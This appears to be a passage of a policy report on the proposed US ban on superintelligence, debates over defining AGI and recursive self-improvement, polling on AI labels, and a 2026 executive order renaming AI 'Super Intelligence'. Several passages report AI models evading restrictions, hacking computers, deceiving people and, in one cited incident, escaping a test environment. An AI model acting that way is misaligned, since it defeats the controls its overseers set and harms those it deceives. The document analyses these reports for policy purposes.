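The bill calls these warning signs "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, they include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six characteristics and bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them.

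Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw the leading models already in use. The first trait on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When they announced the bill, its sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another trait on the list. The criminal penalties, which go up to 20 years in prison, apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

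The best reply is that a model with a listed trait need not be destroyed. In their summary, Sanders and Casar say the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, and that only superintelligence itself would be destroyed. Casar also said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. A program that only reads mammograms has none of the traits described above. The sponsors could also fairly say that they want the bill to cover some of today's models because those models have been escaping control.

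This reply works better for some traits than others. A developer might be able to train a model to refuse to hack. The ability to speed up AI research is much harder to remove, because it comes largely from skill at programming and mathematics, which many customers pay for. If possession is already an offence, a company would also need legal protection while it removed the trait. So Reason seems right that the bill would cover the leading general-purpose models, though "today's AI" is too broad a description of them. A legislator who heard only the word "superintelligence" would not expect the bill to cover these models.

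Some supporters of regulation also had doubts. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of the AI industry, was open to a temporary pause and wanted an AI agency, but called a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI too broad. He also thought the proposal was naive about how hard it is to benchmark what a system can do. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. But some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to Fortune.

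Marcus preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI, that uses neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". Under it, companies could keep developing narrow tools, and systems well below the current frontier in software development, cyber and autonomous abilities. They could build systems with a greater combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority that they could control the systems. This wording avoids comparing AI with people and gives companies a way to earn permission, but it ties the threshold to "the current frontier", which changes over time.

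### From a level of ability to an activity

In November Casar began to emphasize a narrower target, posting "Ban RSI". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Reason notes that the post came a day after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was being used in research and development. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar called a "skinny bill" against RSI "a really important priority" for the new Congress and thought it might attract some Republicans.

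"Recursive self-improvement" refers to something a company does, whereas "AGI" and "superintelligence" refer to how capable a system is. An inspector enforcing a ban on recursive self-improvement wouldn't need to decide whether a model is as capable as people, or which people to compare it with. The ban could also apply inside a company, long before any release. Schuett had already suggested this approach as an alternative to defining AGI.

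The new target is also poorly defined. When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, but Reason found that the term appears there only once, without a definition. An engineer who uses an AI model to fix a few lines of training code is already using AI to build better AI. At the other extreme, a company could let a model choose the experiments, write the code and train its successor with nobody checking. A skinny bill would have to specify where between these two cases the offence begins, for instance by requiring a person to approve each training run. The phrase is also jargon that an adviser would have to explain before a legislator could react to it.

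### What polls and message tests show

The figure quoted most often in support of the campaign comes from a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Campaigners can cite it to a legislator who thinks the idea has no public support. It doesn't show that the word "superintelligence" persuades people, because it doesn't measure how the same respondents would have answered about "AGI" or "advanced AI". As in every poll and test discussed here, the respondents were members of the public, not legislators.

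FLI's 2025 survey comes closer to comparing the terms. Bryson Gillette gave 2,000 adults a description of Expert-level AI and another of Superhuman AI. For Expert-level AI, 56% thought that companies should never develop it, or should do so only after confirming that it was safe and controllable, and 64% thought the same of Superhuman AI. But the survey didn't randomly assign people to one label or the other, and the Superhuman description also listed greater abilities and said that critics warned of "extreme" risks rather than "significant" ones. The eight-point gap probably reflects the more powerful system at least as much as the label. Both figures are majorities, which suggests that an adviser doesn't need the more extreme label to find public support for caution.

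The only randomized comparison of labels among these studies is an older one, in *Appendix C* of a 2019 report on American public opinion. In it, 2,000 people saw a statement that "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" should be carefully managed. Average agreement was 0.09 points lower for "robots" than for "AI" and 0.03 points lower for "AI and robots", and neither difference was statistically significant. The sample was large enough that a big effect would probably have shown up. But the experiment didn't include "AGI" or "superintelligence", and nearly everyone agreed with the statement, which left little room for a label to raise support.

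*Appendix C* also reports a separate experiment in which people saw "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" and picked which of ten applications used that technology. The term changed their answers for nine of the ten. So a label can change what people picture even if it doesn't change whether they want the technology managed. Respondents' support for developing "high-level machine intelligence", a term close in meaning to AGI, was also 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale than their support for developing AI. Like FLI's, that comparison changes both the label and how capable the system is.

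More recent evidence suggests that examples may matter more than labels. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. The first script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

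The second script replaced the executives with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its restricted test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. But between the rounds, the researchers also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing, and they admitted that the risk sounds like Hollywood. Different participants may also have reacted differently, so the effect can't be attributed to the incident alone. The report doesn't compare labels either.

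In the second round of tests, the message worked even though participants brought up science fiction, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. In the first round, people supported the six proposed policies whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. In both rounds, conservatives were more receptive to specific measures, such as government tests or a "kill switch", than to "more regulation" in general. An adviser who wants one of those measures may not need to persuade anyone about superintelligence first.

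## The US order renaming AI "Super Intelligence", September to December 2026

On 22 September 2026, less than three weeks after Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would call all AI "super intelligence" from then on. He signed an order to that effect a week later. The order doesn't change the bill, but it gives the campaigners' main term a second, official meaning broad enough to include spam filters.

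### From the UN speech to the order

Trump said he objected to the old name because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026). In the same speech, he rejected international control of AI, compared warnings about it to a hoax, and promised to encourage super intelligence and not "rein it in". At the time, people were protesting against data centers and worrying about their jobs, and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had recently warned that AI was getting smarter in ways they did not fully understand. Advisers had also warned that public distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. One could infer that a flattering name would be useful in those circumstances, but the reason Trump gave was accuracy.

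There is no sign that Trump was responding to the bill Sanders and Casar had announced on 3 September. Walker could not establish whether Trump had the existing meaning of "superintelligence" in mind, because the White House did not immediately reply to the question.

Trump also asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, which mentions no other consultation behind the order. Walker reports that "superior" had won at least one of Trump's earlier polls. Even the larger vote is very weak evidence about the word's appeal, because the voters were Trump followers who chose to take part, he had already announced his preference at the UN, and "artificial intelligence" was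 not an option.

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It mainly argues that today's "frontier systems" do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and increasingly help people do things that were impossible before. Stanciuc notes that The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) similarly says the name "artificial intelligence" suggests tools that only copy human thinking. (The name dates from John McCarthy's 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth.) This argument would support a new name for the most capable models, but not for the rest of AI, which the order also renames.

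The heads of several leading AI companies signed a separate accord on the day of the order, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary safety agreement titled the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment, so the companies' commitment still used the word "frontier". Stanciuc saw the signatures of Sundar Pichai, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and others on one of two pages that Trump posted with the order, which could give the impression that they had endorsed the new name.

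### What the order changes and what it leaves alone

Federal departments and agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The rule covers letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes, as far as the law permits.

Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Earlier presidential orders do too, so Trump's June order still has "Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in its title, and the National Security Agency can still designate a "covered frontier model". Wiley expects the new term to spread in new guidance and procurement documents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, has already posted a notice that it is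 updating its communications.

The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so it changes the term without changing its scope. The statutory definition, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Trump's January 2025 order for an AI action plan (Federal Register, 2025) took its definition of AI from the same paragraph of the statute.

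Most organizations have to work out how the new term relates to the old one. A company may receive a federal questionnaire about its "SI" while its contracts, internal policies and state law all refer to "AI". Jennifer Dickey, a lawyer who advises on AI and privacy, warns that the two terms may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in every legal context (Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*). For now, the federal term is easy to interpret because it has the same definition that "AI" had.

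That could change, because the order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a federal definition of SI for Congress to enact, including any changes to the statutory definition of AI. Wiley expects the proposal to affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which contains the current definition, and the laws that authorize AI research at several agencies. The deadline was 28 November, and in early December it was unclear whether Kratsios had met it. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the borrowed definition as what the government means by SI.

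The proposal matters to anyone who wants to regulate superintelligence. If Kratsios copies the old definition, the federal term will still mean "all AI". A definition limited to systems that outperform people would be closer to what campaigners mean by the term, but agencies would then be using "SI" for many systems that didn't fit it, unless they went back to calling those systems AI.

### Three readings of "ban superintelligence"

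Suppose a legislator hears the sentence "Congress should ban superintelligence". What it would ban depends on which definition the legislator has in mind.

Under the order, an ordinary spam filter that has learned from millions of past messages is Super Intelligence, because it meets every part of the statutory definition of AI. A person has given it an objective, to keep junk out of the inbox. It takes in each message, applies a model that software built from earlier ones, and decides where the message goes. (A cruder filter that blocks a handwritten list of words might not qualify, because the statute describes systems that form models "through analysis in an automated manner".) The filter that learned from past messages is far from superintelligence under the Sanders–Casar definition, which requires abilities that match or exceed people's in many kinds of task, or in the older sense of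 AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

A leading model of late 2026 is harder to classify. The order's term covers it, but the older meaning of "superintelligence" doesn't, because the model is not far ahead of people in nearly every field. Whether it meets the Sanders–Casar definition is arguable, since OpenAI's president thought that Astra might qualify as AGI. A model that fell just short of that definition could still come under the bill's separate ban on systems with "precursor" traits.

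| System | Order's definition | Sanders–Casar definition | Older meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter that learns from past messages | Yes | No | No |
| Leading model of late 2026 | Yes | Arguable | No |
| Hypothetical system far beyond people in nearly every field | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three definitions cover the hypothetical system. The first, in the statute, refers to "human-defined objectives", whereas campaigners most fear a system that pursues its own objectives. Such a system would probably still count, since the test is whether it *can* work towards goals that people set, and presumably it could.

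In the government's terminology, "ban superintelligence" means "ban AI", a misunderstanding that campaigners chose the word partly to avoid. An opponent of the bill can now accurately say that the federal government counts spam filters as Super Intelligence, and ask why two members of Congress want to ban it.

The spelling reduces confusion somewhat, since the government writes two capitalized words and most people in the field write one. But nobody can hear the difference in a meeting or a committee hearing, and careful writers already mix the forms. Giella describes the order as telling agencies to use "SI or superintelligence", and the summary above Dickey's article also uses one word.

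The order should cause much less trouble in court. An executive order can't alter a statute, and the Sanders–Casar bill has its own definition, which would control how judges read that law. The risk would be greater for a law that used "superintelligence" without defining it. As Maas pointed out, judges often rely on a word's ordinary meaning. After a few years of federal press releases about Super Intelligence, that meaning might be less clear than it was in 2025.

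The renaming could also help campaigners. Guest had expected "superintelligence" to sound like science fiction, but it is less likely to now that the word appears in routine announcements, including one for a White House competition for children. Trump said in early December that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful". But a legislator who is comfortable with the word because it means ordinary software is no closer to worrying about machines that outthink people. Federal agencies may also find such machines awkward to discuss, now that the obvious name for them also refers to all other AI.

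### California, Congress and the agencies

Governor Newsom responded within a day with an order of 30 September that directs California's agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", whatever term the federal government uses. The press release, the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), had the subtitle "Signs executive order declaring the obvious". Giella describes Newsom's order as a direct contradiction of Trump's. The wording conflicts, but both orders can legally stand because Trump's binds federal agencies and Newsom's binds California's.

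On 1 December Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that from the next year Congress would not call AI "SI". He made an exception for a frontier language model that is "close to, or has reached" the level of superintelligence. This exception keeps the older meaning only loosely, because a company could describe its newest model as close to superintelligence well before anyone could show that it was. Lieu is also only one member, and the others will have to decide for themselves if the science adviser's proposal reaches Congress.

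Trump made the choice of term a test of loyalty. On 8 October he posted that anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY", although Axios found that his own White House was still using the term (Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026)). The menu on the order's own web page includes a link to "Lead the World in AI". On 27 October Trump urged the Wall Street Journal to adopt "SI" and promised to remove the old phrase from relevant documents "and everything else". EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026) notes that the post gave no date and no means of enforcement. Still, an adviser who says "AI" in a federal office, or "SI" in a Democrat's office, may now seem to be taking a side. "Frontier AI" and "advanced AI" don't entirely avoid this problem, since both contain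 "AI".

Federal officials have mostly complied, according to Giella, but unevenly. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, a program to strengthen the AI supply chain, introduces it as a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced research awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects listed have "AI" in their names. Some of this is probably older wording that the order allows. The department's guidance of 14 October told staff that they did not need to update anything already published, and some project titles may be older than the order.

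### Does the name inflate ordinary AI?

Terrill reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. David Litt argues in *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* (2026) that people already put too much emphasis on "intelligence" and too little on "artifice". On that view, "artificial" was the useful half of the old name because it reminded people that AI is a manufactured product.

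These critics are plainly right about most of what the order covers, such as spam filters, which are not superintelligent in any sense. Their criticism is weaker for the leading models. The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao, whose article ChinaTechNews summarizes, argues that a new name won't fix AI's economic problems and that generative models can still do only explicit and highly repetitive work. The claim about repetitive work is out of date, since some models are so skilled at hacking that their developers restricted access to them. Jiang also complains that productivity gains remain concentrated among software developers and data center operators, but the name doesn't affect whether that is true.

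Guy Zidkia, who runs a company called mylo AI, defended the change, telling Giella that it "acknowledges the direction" in which the technology is already moving. But Zidkia also defined superintelligence as surpassing the best human minds in virtually every field, so even he was defending the name as a forecast, whereas a regulator needs a term for what a system can do today.

### Campaigners and diplomats after the order

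The rename does not seem to have stopped Sanders from using "superintelligence". In early December he called AI a "national emergency" and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which suggests that he still expected listeners to understand "superintelligence" to mean something narrower than AI. Casar began to emphasize recursive self-improvement (RSI) in November, after the order. But his "Ban RSI" post came a day after METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research, which is a likelier prompt than a change in federal style. Still, "RSI" has the advantage that the government hasn't given it another meaning.

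Diplomats have a similar difficulty. On 23 September, the day after Trump's speech, Kratsios set out the administration's approach to SI at a UN Security Council meeting on "artificial intelligence and international security". Three days later the United States and China agreed to set up a formal dialogue, which ChinaTechNews calls an "AI dialogue", with a session planned for November. Either name will do for a general conversation, but if the two countries promised not to build superintelligence, they would already be breaking that promise under the American order's definition.
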